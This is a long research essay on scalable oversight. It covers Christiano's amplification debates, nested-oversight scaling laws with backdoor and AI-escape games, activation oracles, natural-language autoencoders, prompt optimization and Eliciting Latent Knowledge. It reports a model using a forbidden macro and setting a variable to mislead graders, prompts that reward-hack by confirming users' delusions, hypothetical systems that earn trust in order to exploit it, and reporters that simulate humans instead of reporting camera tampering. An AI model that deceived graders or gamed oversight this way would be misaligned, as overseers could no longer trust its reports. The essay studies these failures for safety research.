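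Christiano replied that a universal reasoner may rely on an intuition "because it works". The group can check the AI's past results, conclude that its intuitions about theorems are usually right, and use them. The group has to do more only when the intuition also implies things it can't check in the same way. Even then, the group can often reason that a method with a good record will probably keep working, because this is simpler than assuming the method works only where someone can check it.

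The difficult case is a system that gives true answers to earn trust and plans to exploit that trust later. Suppose the overseer considers an honest system 99 times as likely as one that is honest only when its answers can be checked. Both would answer 3,900 checkable questions correctly, so the overseer's odds would still be 99 to 1 afterward. Correct answers can show that a system is competent, but the overseer has to know something about its reasoning to learn what it will do when nobody can check.

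Wei Dai guessed that HCH would have to reverse-engineer the AI, working out how its methods succeed and then reasoning the same way. Christiano had assumed that HCH could dominate a computation with a budget only a constant number of times larger than the computation's, but Wei Dai saw no reason to expect this. HCH might have to untangle a very convoluted program, or develop a new theory of how to reason about unproved mathematics, before it understood why the AI tried one proof and not another. If the work required grew with the square of the program's budget, a program of a million steps would take a trillion steps to understand.

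Another commenter replied that a weaker version, in which the group rejects any computation it can't understand within its budget, might be enough for some uses. This would be safer, but it would discard the learned concepts that make a rival's system more capable.

Wei Dai then argued that an overseer who understood everything in a network would be programming it by hand, making small changes through gradient descent. There are far better ways to write a program, so such a system could hardly compete with ordinary machine learning. Nobody answered at first, and Wei Dai later raised the question again in a separate post.

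Christiano answered that the overseer needs to understand "what facts the model 'knows'", which is less than understanding everything it does. He mentioned linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. A statistician can understand everything the fitted line implies, yet fitting it is much easier than choosing its slope by hand. This answers the comparison with hand programming, at least for simple models. For a network with billions of weights, nobody has shown that identifying such facts is much easier than reverse-engineering the network.

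### What happens when each model oversees the next

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how often a chain of overseers would succeed. In their scheme, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. They had language models of different strengths play four games, with one side as the overseer and the other trying to defeat it.

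They measured strength in Elo points, as in chess, and took each model's general ability from a public ranking based on people's preferences between answers. If the opponent is d points better at a game than the overseer, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400))

An opponent 400 points better wins ten times as often as it loses. Engels and colleagues used the results to estimate how a model's skill at each role depends on its general ability. They then calculated the chance of success for a chain whose final opponent is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability, using the number of steps that made success most likely.

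| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five players must identify the one hidden opponent among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must choose the correct side without seeing the source text | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Find hidden behaviour in a program that passes its tests | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. But stronger judges did better, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them.

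Backdoor Code is the game most like Yudkowsky's cube program. Stronger attackers won more often, mainly because more of their backdoors worked. They were no more likely to get a working backdoor past the overseer. Even the best attackers did not win significantly more than half their games against the weakest overseers. The low figure in the table is a projection to larger differences in ability, and the backdoors were simple and often would be obvious to a person.

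The formula also shows that small gaps aren't enough for the small-gap argument, because dividing a gap into steps can make the whole chain less safe even though each step is safer. Suppose the overseer and opponent are equally skilled when their general ability is equal, and skill rises point for point with ability. With a total gap of 400 points, a single overseer succeeds 9% of the time. With two steps of 200 points, each overseer succeeds 24% of the time, but both must succeed, which happens only 6% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, the chance that all four succeed is below 2%.

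This changes if the overseer has an advantage at equal ability. Engels and colleagues plot one example in which this advantage is 200 points and the total gap is 500. Oversight succeeds 15% of the time with one step, 18% with two and 16% with three. With a larger advantage, more steps help and success becomes much more likely. The argument for small gaps therefore depends on the overseer having some other advantage.

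Christiano wanted his overseer to have two advantages that the overseers in these games lacked. First, his overseer is a large group that should be stronger than the model it trains. Each overseer in these games was a single model or a few players, and in the projected chains it was weaker than its opponent. Second, he wanted the overseer to see the model's internal state, but these overseers saw only words and code. The results are therefore more a warning about oversight without these advantages than a test of his proposal. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, and they assumed that failures at different steps of their chains are independent.

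### Asking a network about another network's activations

Researchers have since built activation oracles, which are very close to the explanation-generating network that Christiano proposed. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes it to the next. An activation oracle is a copy of the model with a small number of additional trained weights. It takes the original model's activations and a question in plain English, such as "Is this statement true?", and writes an answer.

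Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained their oracles on about a million examples, including questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and predictions of the words just before or after the passage the activations came from. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took ten hours on one graphics processor, so this kind of oversight need not take much computing.

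They then tested oracles on models separately trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word but never says it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. Another test used models trained on facts about invented people. Oracles for three openly available models received only activations from a sentence containing a person's name, and correctly answered about 14% of questions about that person. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

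This is impressive, because the secrets appeared nowhere in the text and the oracles had never trained on activations from these altered models. But it is far from epistemic dominance, because the openly available models could answer over 80% of open-ended questions about the invented people when asked directly. An observer who heard both answers would usually trust the model over its oracle. The comparison is slightly unfair to the oracles, because the activations may not contain every fact when the model has read only a name.

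Karvonen and colleagues also found that oracles often guess wrong and answer even when they have little basis. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too vague to check.

Researchers can also train an oracle only on questions whose answers they already know. It may generalise to others, but nobody can directly teach it to report a concept that no person has identified. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for known answers by training two networks together. One turns an activation h into a text z, and the other turns z back into an activation AR(z). Training reduces the squared difference between the two activations, ‖h − AR(z)‖². A text that omits something important about h gives a worse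 reconstruction.

The pairs were scored on a scale where 0 means always guessing the average activation and 1 means perfect reconstruction. They scored 0.3 to 0.4 after initial training on summaries of text and 0.6 to 0.8 by the end.

Anthropic used this method while testing its models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The explanations repeatedly mentioned that the user's first language was Russian, well before the model wrote any Russian. This led researchers to training examples in which somebody had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

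In a case similar to the cube program, Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, was instructed not to use macros, which automate steps in a program. It used one anyway and set a variable stating that it had not. A reader could find the macro in the script, but the explanations described the variable's purpose, which was to mislead whoever graded the work. The model's written output contained none of this reasoning.

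To test whether the explanations reflect something that affects behaviour, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked at a rhyme that the model was about to end with "rabbit". They edited the explanation to refer to a mouse instead of a rabbit, converted it back into an activation, and used the difference to adjust the model. About half the time, the model changed its rhyme accordingly.

### When a useful explanation is false

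The explanations also contain many false statements. For a text about Korean history, one explanation named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred across neighbouring words. They could check claims about the text the model had read, but nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes, so for those claims they looked for other evidence, such as the faulty training examples.

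A good reconstruction doesn't prove that an explanation is true. The two networks could develop a private code in which a false phrase reliably stands for something else. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that such codes consistently appeared in artificial settings where the researchers knew the right answers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of them in their own networks, where rewording or translating the explanations hardly affected the reconstructions. But those changes preserve the meaning of a false claim, so they might not reveal a code that depends on that meaning.

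*Train the Model, Not the Reader* proposes training the original model so that simple calculations can recover chosen facts from its activations. Those facts should then be easier to verify, but somebody has to choose them in advance, so the method again leaves out concepts that nobody has thought of.

More training doesn't reliably solve the problem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Chen, 2026) found that explanations became more useful but included more unsupported details. Chen used a different training method to slow the increase in unsupported details while keeping most of the gain in usefulness. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) tested whether explanations could reveal hidden knowledge or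 show that a hint had misled a model. Performance on every test improved early in training, but longer training made some results worse. Bazzani and Mossing also extended the method to use activations from several layers and positions, and separately found ways to reduce the number of false claims.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that nothing in the usual training requires an explanation to rule out other accounts of the same activation. An overseer of the cube program would need an explanation that does, because "this code solves the cube" is true whether or not the code also sends signals. The reconstruction score is of limited help. Even at 0.8, a fifth of the variation in the activations is missing from the text, and the score can't show whether that fifth is noise or a concept the explanation left out.

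## Forecasting from a billion examples: putting what is learned into readable text

A concept missing from an explanation would matter less if the overseers could learn it from the data themselves. In *Inaccessible Information* (2020), Christiano gave reasons to doubt they always could. He imagined a model that predicts what Alice will say next. To do this well, the model may build a detailed picture of her thoughts. Its trainers can compare its predictions with what she says, but they can't check the model's answer to "What is Alice thinking?"

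Christiano calls information *accessible* if trainers can check it directly, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable facts right would also report it correctly. For example, a model that forecasts tomorrow by simulating physics accurately might also forecast next month. Any other information is *inaccessible*.

If trainers rewarded plausible and consistent answers about Alice's thoughts, a model could earn that reward by predicting which answer they would most readily believe. Christiano suspected that this policy might even be easier to learn than honest reporting, which needs an extra mechanism to put the model's representation of Alice into words.

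Alex Flint gave a scientific example in *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020). In a world with machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics, people could train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions and get excellent forecasts without learning anything about gravity. Christiano was less worried about scientific theories, which are usually simple, than about patterns that resemble intuitions. For example, a programmer may sense that some code will be hard to maintain, and their best argument may be that such guesses have usually been right before.

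A system that ignored inaccessible information would be at a disadvantage. Christiano compared it to a company that makes every decision by testing which option improves an easily measured number. The company would erode whatever it didn't measure, such as customer goodwill and code quality.

He concluded that amplification and debate were unlikely to be enough on their own, because some inaccessible knowledge would never come up during amplification and so would never reach the distilled model. This concedes much of the 2018 objection. He still considered amplification by far the best concrete strategy, and told a commenter that he was trying to identify the hard cases and had not become more pessimistic.

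### From a forecaster to a text

A month later, Christiano proposed a way around the problem in *Learning the prior* (2020). Suppose D is a set of past questions with known answers, and D* is a set of questions about the coming years. The usual approach fits a network to D and runs it on D*. Many networks would fit D about equally well but disagree about D*, so the forecasts depend on the method's *prior*, meaning how strongly it favours each hypothesis before it is given any data. A network's prior is largely a side effect of how people train it, and may favour small weights or whatever gradient descent finds most easily. Christiano wanted to use a person's prior instead.

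He built up the method in steps, starting with the case where both sets are small. A person can then read all of D, learn from it, and forecast the answers to D* without machine learning.

If D* is too large for that, people can forecast a random sample of it, and a network f can learn to predict their forecasts for the rest. People still do the reasoning from past to future, while the network only has to answer more questions of the kind it trained on, which networks do well.

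If D contains a billion examples, nobody can read it. At one example per second, it would take about 32 years without a break. Christiano therefore adds a background text Z, a few pages long, which the person takes as given. Z might contain some methods for extrapolating trends, a few assumptions, and estimates such as how many others each person with a disease infects. The person judges how plausible Z is, and how likely each answer y to a question x would be if Z were true. A computer then looks for the Z that maximises

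log Prior(Z) + Σ log f(y|x, Z)

Prior(Z) is the person's judgement of how plausible the text is. f(y|x, Z) is the network's estimate of the probability that the person would give to the true answer y. The sum covers every example in D, but the person never has to think about more than one at a time. Once the computer has found the best text, people use it to forecast a sample of D*, and f learns from those forecasts.

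The score is in bits if the logarithms are base 2. Suppose Z1 is a simple rule of thumb, and Z2 is a more detailed theory that seems less plausible in advance but predicts better.

| Text | Prior | Probability given to each observation | Score after 50 observations | Score after 100 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z1 | 2^-10 | 0.6 | −46.8 | −83.7 |
| Z2 | 2^-40 | 0.8 | −56.1 | −72.2 |

Z1 starts 30 bits ahead, but Z2 gains about 0.4 bits with each observation and takes the lead at the 73rd. This is Bayes' rule in logarithmic form, assuming the examples are independent given Z. With a billion examples, a 30-bit difference in the prior would hardly matter between texts that predict differently. The prior matters most when two texts fit D equally well but make different predictions on D*.

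### Why f must not learn from the data

In the comments, Charlie Steiner asked what would stop f from storing facts about the world in its weights. Christiano answered that f learns only to predict what the person would say and never trains on the true answers.

Suppose an event happened in 90% of the cases in D, but a person who has read Z would give it a probability of 50%. If f trained on D, it would learn to output 90% and keep the reason in its weights. Z could stay blank, and f would have the same prior as any ordinary network. But if f trains on the person's judgements, it outputs 50%, and the only way to improve the score is to add something to Z that would lead the person to say 90%.

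The French word *bredouille* shows how this could help a group without a translator's skill, even if nobody in it knows the word or thinks to ask about it. Suppose a person who knows no French gives the word a probability of one in 1,000 when translating a sentence about a fisherman who caught nothing. Adding a line to Z that explains the word might raise this to one in two, which improves the score by about nine bits each time the word appears in D. If the line makes Z less plausible by 30 bits, the gain exceeds that penalty by the word's fourth appearance.

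This is a real answer to premise 4, that the distilled model learns only what the group can demonstrate or reward. The group's beliefs now depend partly on the data, and the group only has to apply what the search has found. It also deals with premise 2, at least for concepts that can be put into words, because the search finds the wording so that people don't have to.

The method also gives some protection against the private codes that two networks can develop when they train together to explain activations. Because f imitates a human reader, a strange phrase in Z improves the score only if it would change a person's predictions, provided the imitation is accurate.

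### Huskies on snow

Beth Barnes gave the method a new name and a simpler example in *Imitative Generalisation* (2021). People want to label photographs of dogs by breed but don't know all the breeds. They have a set of labelled photographs in which every husky is on snow, and an unlabelled set in which some huskies are on grass.

An ordinary network might learn that a photograph shows a husky if the bottom half has many white pixels. This rule works perfectly on the labelled photographs but fails when the husky is on grass. In Barnes's scheme, Z is a set of written instructions, and one candidate is "A husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks rather like a wolf." Both rules fit the labelled photographs equally well, so the choice between them depends on the prior, and a person finds the second far more plausible. People then use the instructions to label some of the new photographs, including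 huskies on grass, and a network learns from their labels.

Barnes pointed out that nobody needs such an elaborate method for dogs, because people could read a guide to dog breeds or study the labelled photographs themselves. The method is for subjects that have no guide and whose patterns are too complicated to work out from a few examples. Even with dogs, Barnes thought that written descriptions might work less well than the unconscious pattern-matching people develop by looking at pictures. Diagrams might help there, but it is much less clear what would help a person follow instructions about how proteins fold.

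### A library that nobody can read

Christiano listed two main problems with the basic method. First, it is competitive only if finding Z is nearly as easy as training a network on D directly, and finding Z looks harder. Second, forecasts made from a few pages of notes would not match even those of a person who had spent years practising on D.

To solve the second problem, he proposed making Z much larger and using amplification or debate to read it. Z could be a library of facts and rules of thumb. Two AI debaters could argue about what to predict if everything in the library were true, and quote short passages to a human judge who would understand almost none of the rest.

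A text of trillions of words is too long to write out, so Christiano suggested that another model could represent it implicitly. The simplest version would output any word of Z given its position. He doubted that a flat text would work, and preferred a tree in which each complex object is described in terms of slightly simpler ones, until the descriptions are short enough for a person to read. The model then only has to unpack one step at a time. If each description had ten parts, twelve steps would reach any of a trillion passages.

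This brings back the difficulties of amplification, because somebody has to judge how plausible the whole library is, and its claims may depend on one another in complicated ways. Christiano thought people might find it easier to compare two versions of the library than to give one a probability, and comparisons would be enough for the search. But obfuscated arguments would still be a problem, since a false passage in a vast library could be as hard to find as a false step in a long argument.

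A commenter, jon_crescent, asked why the group couldn't just consult D directly. It could, but it would have to work out what to do with a billion examples every time it answered a question. Z lets the group do that work once and reuse the result. Christiano added that the group would still need a way to learn as much from D as an ordinary network does, without making the resulting model unsafe.

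### How hard is the search?

Gradient descent makes small changes to a model's weights, but text can't change by small amounts because there is nothing halfway between "wolf" and "fox". With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible texts of 100 words. *Decoupling Memory from Context* (2026), a paper about language models that store what they learn as text, describes the same obstacle. Ordinary gradient methods are unavailable, so existing methods have a model propose candidate texts and then choose among them.

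Christiano suggested that people could guide the search by writing possible texts or suggesting edits to the current one. A model would learn to imitate these proposals and represent each text as a short list of numbers. The computer could then search by adjusting those numbers. He thought it quite plausible that this would be easier than searching over networks, but called the whole design an open problem and said he was nowhere near a convincing argument that it could work.

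For some subjects, a short text would be enough. The laws of motion and gravity, with the masses and starting positions of the planets, fit on a few pages and would predict the planets' movements very well. Many useful patterns probably can't be described so briefly. In the grammar-book experiments, written explanations added little to a set of examples. Z can contain examples too, but its readers must then be able to learn from them.

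When jon_crescent asked how large Z would have to be, Christiano said he expected it to be about as large as the network it competes with, because the network's weights already compress what D teaches. A network with a billion weights, which is small today, takes up about two gigabytes, as much as 330 million words of English. Reading that many words would take about 11 years full-time.

This was Christiano's main reservation. To be competitive, Z would have to look "quite a lot like the weights of a neural network", yet people would have to be able to reason with it. He had originally imagined a Z far larger than the network, held by another model, but said he had become less optimistic about this kind of compression. He wanted to first solve the problem for a person with unlimited time to study a Z the size of the network.

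This considerably weakens the reply to premise 2. The method makes learned concepts usable by people only if a readable version exists and isn't vastly longer than the weights. The *bredouille* example works because the concept takes one line to state, but nobody knows what a written account of everything a vision network has learned would look like.

### A network with labels

Barnes proposed a version in which Z contains a neural network as well as text. The text describes what the parts of the network do, and the search adjusts the weights and the descriptions together. For example, the text might describe neuron 327 as detecting dogs' ears and the final neuron as detecting huskies. A person who trusts these descriptions can run the network and read the answer from its output.

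Barnes explained the advantage with the example of a blind person who has to identify the dogs. Written instructions alone would have to start with individual pixels and describe how to find edges, then shapes, and so on. If the person had labelled detectors for fluffy coats and floppy ears, the network would handle the details of vision. The text would be much shorter, and the search could start from a network that ordinary training had already fitted to the labelled photographs.

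The labels might still be wrong, since calling the snow detector a husky detector would work just as well on the labelled photographs. Barnes hoped the human prior would prevent this, because a person could see that the supposed husky detector responded to snow without using ears or tail, and would judge the label implausible.

That protection depends on people knowing what a correct explanation should look like. Most people know that a husky on grass is still a husky, but few could say whether a labelled network for folding proteins makes sense. Barnes acknowledged that nobody knew what kind of labels would give people all of a network's knowledge, and described the method as a research proposal rather than an algorithm. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) later gave counterexamples to the method in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

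### Failures that the method leaves in place

Several commenters on *Learning the prior* asked whether a human prior would make f safe. One of them, ESRogs, suspected that the network's strange prior would return when f learned to imitate people. Christiano replied that the network's prior matters mainly when the questions change between training and use. Trainers can draw as many examples from D* as they need, so the kind of question doesn't change.

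Daniel Kokotajlo then imagined a network that trains on N answers, then gives 10N more, and chooses a catastrophic answer on average once in every 10N questions. It has about a 10% chance of giving one during training, but a 63% chance of giving at least one afterwards. Christiano agreed that the method guarantees only good average quality, and that rare failures need a separate solution. But he pointed out that trainers can't correct bad answers unless they can recognise them, and that his method was meant to give them the knowledge to do so.

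He also accepted that f would still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly so that a network misclassifies them. The method changes what f learns to imitate, but f is an ordinary network and may still imitate its target inaccurately.

### Learning stored as text

Researchers have since made language models learn by rewriting their instructions instead of adjusting their weights. They didn't design these experiments to test Christiano's proposal, and the experiments differ greatly from it. A language model reads the text and already has many concepts from ordinary training, whereas f should imitate a person. The search also keeps whatever text earns the most reward, whether or not a person finds it plausible. The results still show how well a search over readable text can compete with changing the weights.

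*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that starts with a simple prompt, the written instructions a model receives with each task. The model attempts a few tasks. A language model then reads the attempts, the scores and any comments from the scoring program, such as error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on those tasks, it joins a pool of candidates. The method usually builds on prompts that are the best in the pool for at least one task, because a search that always builds on the prompt with the best overall score tends to get stuck.

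Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with reinforcement learning on Qwen3 8B, a small open model. Reinforcement learning adjusted the model's weights over 24,000 attempts at each task, while GEPA used about 3,900 attempts on average and left the weights unchanged.

| Task | Starting prompt | Reinforcement learning | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions using several documents | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
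| Follow precise instructions | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| Check claims against several documents | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 |
| Get help from another model without revealing private details | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 |
| Solve competition problems (AIME 2025) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Solve other mathematics problems (LiveBench) | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

The learned prompts are fairly detailed and easy to read. One prompt, for finding a second document when the first is not enough, includes advice to search for the wider region if the first document gives the population of only a small parish. Prompts learned with Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of GPT-4.1 Mini, a model from another company, from 53.0 to 62.0, so the text contained advice that another model could use and was not just a code that suited one network.

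This is good evidence that text can be an efficient way to learn from few examples, but much weaker evidence about learning from a billion, where small adjustments to the weights can draw on far more data. The advantage was also largest on tasks where the model mainly needed to know what to look for, and reinforcement learning did better on the competition problems.

*TextualRL* (Huai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gains with newer models. Its method has a model attempt the same task several times, compares the successes with the failures, and edits a shared set of instructions. It keeps the edits only if they improve results on separate tasks. Across six sets of tasks, this raised GPT-5.5's average score from about 59% to 83%, while instructions written by people raised it to about 74%.

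The largest difference was in mathematics, where the human instructions reached 38% and the learned ones 67%. A search over text can therefore find useful advice that people didn't think to write down, which is what Christiano needs. But Huai and colleagues compared their method with other ways of improving text, not with training the weights. On GPT-5.5, it was only 0.9 points better than the best of the other text methods.

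### When readable text has a hidden effect

Biddulph and colleagues came closer to Christiano's purpose, because they wanted to see what a model had learned. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Misalignment Legible* (2026), they used GEPA on three tasks with deliberately faulty rewards. In one, the reward encouraged a model to confirm the delusions of users who trusted AI and to correct the same delusions in sceptical users. GEPA produced a prompt that told the model to check its memories of the user, decide whether the user trusted AI, and answer accordingly. Models trained by reinforcement learning learned similar behaviour but rarely mentioned the user's level of trust in their written reasoning.

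In all three tasks, prompts that often caused cheating usually described it openly. Biddulph and colleagues could therefore have a language model delete only the bad instructions, which reduced the cheating and improved performance on the intended task. Ordinary weights can't be edited this way because nobody knows which ones to delete.

However, in two of the three tasks, no prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning. Biddulph and colleagues suggested that some strategies may be inherently hard to put into words, which Wei Dai's objection would predict. They narrowed the gap by showing GEPA examples from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. They expected better methods to narrow it further, so the result doesn't establish a permanent limit.

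A commenter saw big similarities to imitative generalisation and knew of no earlier experiments on that idea. The most important difference is in the sentences that still caused cheating after the edits. One was an instruction to use jargon such as "Neurological" and "Quantum", which made the model more likely to support a user's delusions with pseudoscience. Another described the model as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script". In a test where a fake grading script contained a wrong answer, that description made the model copy the answer more often.

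Agrawal and colleagues deliberately produced a more extreme case by having GEPA search for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. They found a prompt with a few irrelevant facts, including that honey never spoils. It cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on the AIME 2025 problems from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its responses with the words "final answer" instead of a number. Nobody would guess this effect from reading the prompt, even though its text is easy to understand. A person solving the same problems would ignore the irrelevant facts, so a network that imitated people well enough should ignore them too.

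## The guarded diamond: when training finds what assisted humans do not

Even if a search found a readable account of everything a network has learned, people would still have to connect it to the things they care about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (December 2021) gave reasons to think this might fail. It concluded that a model could still know important facts that its overseers would never learn, even if amplification, debate and imitative generalisation all worked as intended. Christiano, who had founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) earlier that year, wrote the document with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. The problem that the critics had raised in 2018 was now close to the centre of his research.

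### The vault and the reporter

An AI guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Its main part, a network called the predictor, takes the first part of a camera video and a sequence of actions, and predicts the rest of the video. The AI searches for action sequences whose predicted video looks good to people, and carries them out. Many of these plans are too complicated to follow, so people judge them only by the predicted video.

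The camera will show a diamond if the AI keeps thieves out. It will also show one if a robber puts a screen showing a picture of the diamond in front of the lens and takes the real one. To predict this second video correctly, the predictor must represent the screen somewhere in its calculations, and in that sense it "knows" about the tampering.

Christiano and colleagues wanted to train the system to report such facts. They would add a second output, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" If the answer was no, people could reject the plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

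The obvious way to train a reporter is on simple episodes, where people are sure what happened, in the hope that it stays truthful in harder ones. But two very different reporters would do equally well in this training. A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has computed about the diamond and expresses it in terms humans understand. For example, if the predictor stores what is at each position in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the predicted video would believe and gives that as the answer.

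The table shows how each would answer the question about the pedestal.

| Episode | Person's answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays where it is | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No | No |
| A robber uses a screen, but its edge is visible | No | No | No |
| A robber uses a screen that looks perfect | Yes | No | Yes |

If the training data contain only the first three kinds of episode, neither reporter makes a mistake, so the labels don't push gradient descent toward the translator. Adding the fourth kind makes matters worse, because the person's label is wrong and the translator's true answer is scored as an error. With one such label in 10,000, the simulator would score 100% and the translator 99.99%.

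This is premise 4 in a very simple form, because the group rewards its own beliefs about the video.

It isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, though Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible at first sight that translation would come more naturally. The activation oracles of 2025 learned in a similar way and sometimes revealed a secret that a model didn't state. But the researchers could check the answer because they had chosen the secret, and nobody could check it with a perfect screen.

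### What a counterexample proves

Christiano and colleagues organised their research as a game. A "builder" proposes a way to train the reporter, and a "breaker" describes a possible, though not necessarily likely, situation in which the reporter would give a plainly wrong answer even though the predictor had the information to answer correctly. For example, the breaker assumes that people and the predictor reason with Bayes nets, which are diagrams of variables where each variable's probability depends on the variables that point to it. No real network or person reasons exactly like this, but a method that works in every case should work in this one.

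A counterexample therefore proves that a method isn't guaranteed to work, but it doesn't show that the method would fail on the networks people actually train. Christiano and colleagues wanted a guarantee because they feared that methods tested on weaker models might stop working soon after models surpassed people, leaving little time to replace the methods.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is more optimistic about practice. Its plan for a powerful AI that arrived at short notice is to train many different reporters, treat an action as suspect if even one reports tampering, and push amplification and debate as far as possible. The report says this might well be enough for cases like the diamond, but almost certainly not for large models that have learned to carry out searches of their own.

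### When science costs too much

The builder's first improvement is to have a person operate the vault and try to fool other people. Suppose the camera software has a hundred flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. If the operator supplies the label, a reporter that copies the observer will give the wrong answer.

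The breaker answers with a reporter that imitates a more thorough observer, who checks all hundred flaws. This reporter passes the training but still misses an attack that depends on something no person knows, such as an obscure property of transistors that corrupts the computer's memory.

The builder then has AI systems help people learn about transistors and anything else they are missing. Amplification is a way to train these helpers. Christiano and colleagues assume that the helpers are honest and as useful as their abilities allow. They use "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their understanding, including reading, arguing and running experiments. As people understand the world better, they can label more episodes correctly.

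They call the counterexample "gradient descent is more efficient than science", but their argument is more cautious than that name. Gradient descent and science change a model of the world in different ways, so there is no particular reason to expect them to reach the same knowledge for the same effort. Either might take less effort for a given kind of knowledge. So training helpers that can teach people everything the predictor knows might take far more computation than training the predictor did.

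Their example is a future version of AlphaFold, the network that predicts the shapes of proteins. Training it might cost much less than training a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. People could come to rely on such networks throughout biology while knowing little about them except that their predictions were good.

Suppose training the predictor takes 100 units of computation and teaching people everything it has learned would take 1,000. A developer with only ten extra units has to leave most of that knowledge unexplained. A reporter that imitates the best-informed people those ten units can produce will pass every test those people can set, but it will miss tampering that relies on the unexplained knowledge.

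This restates premises 1 and 3 in terms of efficiency. In 2018 the critics doubted that a group could use certain concepts at all, whereas this argument says only that a group might not acquire them efficiently enough. The result is much the same for a developer with rivals, but a claim about efficiency is easier to test than a claim about what people can ever think. Christiano and colleagues gave no measurements, and accepted that somebody might yet show that groups of people can learn whatever gradient descent can.

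### A better model with no diamond in it

If gradient descent is more effective than human science, the builder can use imitative generalisation to let people adopt what it finds. If searching for better beliefs takes no more resources than ordinary training, scientists no longer have to make discoveries as quickly as gradient descent does.

The breaker's reply is *ontology mismatch*, where a model describes the world in terms that don't correspond to those people use. The builder hopes that people will learn about transistors and keep their ideas of diamonds and robbers. But the model that predicts best might not include diamonds or robbers. A person who reasoned with it could predict every pixel of the video and still be unable to tell whether the diamond was in the room. The familiar labels might also remain but change meaning, which would be worse if nobody noticed.

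One can easily imagine an AI that thinks in terms of atoms while people think in terms of solid objects, though Christiano and colleagues considered such a tidy mismatch unlikely. An AI might also predict politics from principles that never mention what any individual believes. Christiano and colleagues worried most about "messy" mismatches that no one could describe neatly, and pointed out that researchers recognise some of what happens inside a large language model but not much of it.

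This makes premise 2 harder to answer. The *bredouille* example suggested that a search could find words for a concept people lack. Here the search has found a complete model, but people still can't use it to answer the question they care about.

Christiano and colleagues didn't think this was hopeless. They imagined aliens giving us the code that runs our universe, along with a program that turns it into video. Humanity might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover those rules, but perhaps only a few years to work out which parts of the code correspond to people and tables, because the right answer might "click into place". But they didn't have a method that would recognise the right correspondence for every model. They called this problem *ontology identification*, and couldn't say whether it made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty.

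### Making the simulator harder to learn

The builder can also change what training rewards without changing the labels. Christiano and colleagues tried five penalties that should make training less likely to produce the human simulator.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator might still win |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs to locate a few concepts, while the simulator needs a whole model of a person | In a large enough predictor, locating those concepts is the more complicated job |
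| Computing time | It looks up what the predictor has already worked out | Imitating a person may be quick in every training episode |
| Use of late steps in the predictor's calculation | It can answer before the predictor has finished the video | What a person will believe may be settled before what really happens |
| Working with many different predictors | It depends on how one predictor stores its knowledge | It can recognise its own predictor and deliberately fail with others |
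| Inconsistent answers across episodes | True answers fit together without extra work | It can learn to pass the checks that people are able to make |

Suppose a simulator of a person always needs a billion weights, while a translator needs one weight for every thousand in the predictor. The translator is simpler until the predictor reaches a trillion weights. Above that size, the penalty on complexity favours the simulator.

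The third penalty fails when a careful robber tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if no one will notice. Once the robber controls the camera, people are certain to see a diamond, but the theft is not yet certain. A reporter that stops as soon as it can predict what people will believe can therefore answer earlier than one that waits to determine whether the diamond is stolen, and its answer is wrong if the theft happens.

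None of these penalties worked in every case, but they narrowed the cases in which training would favor the simulator. Christiano and colleagues ended up unsure whether there was a fundamental obstacle or just a series of technical ones. Christiano thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for the worst case exists.

### What this concedes to the critics

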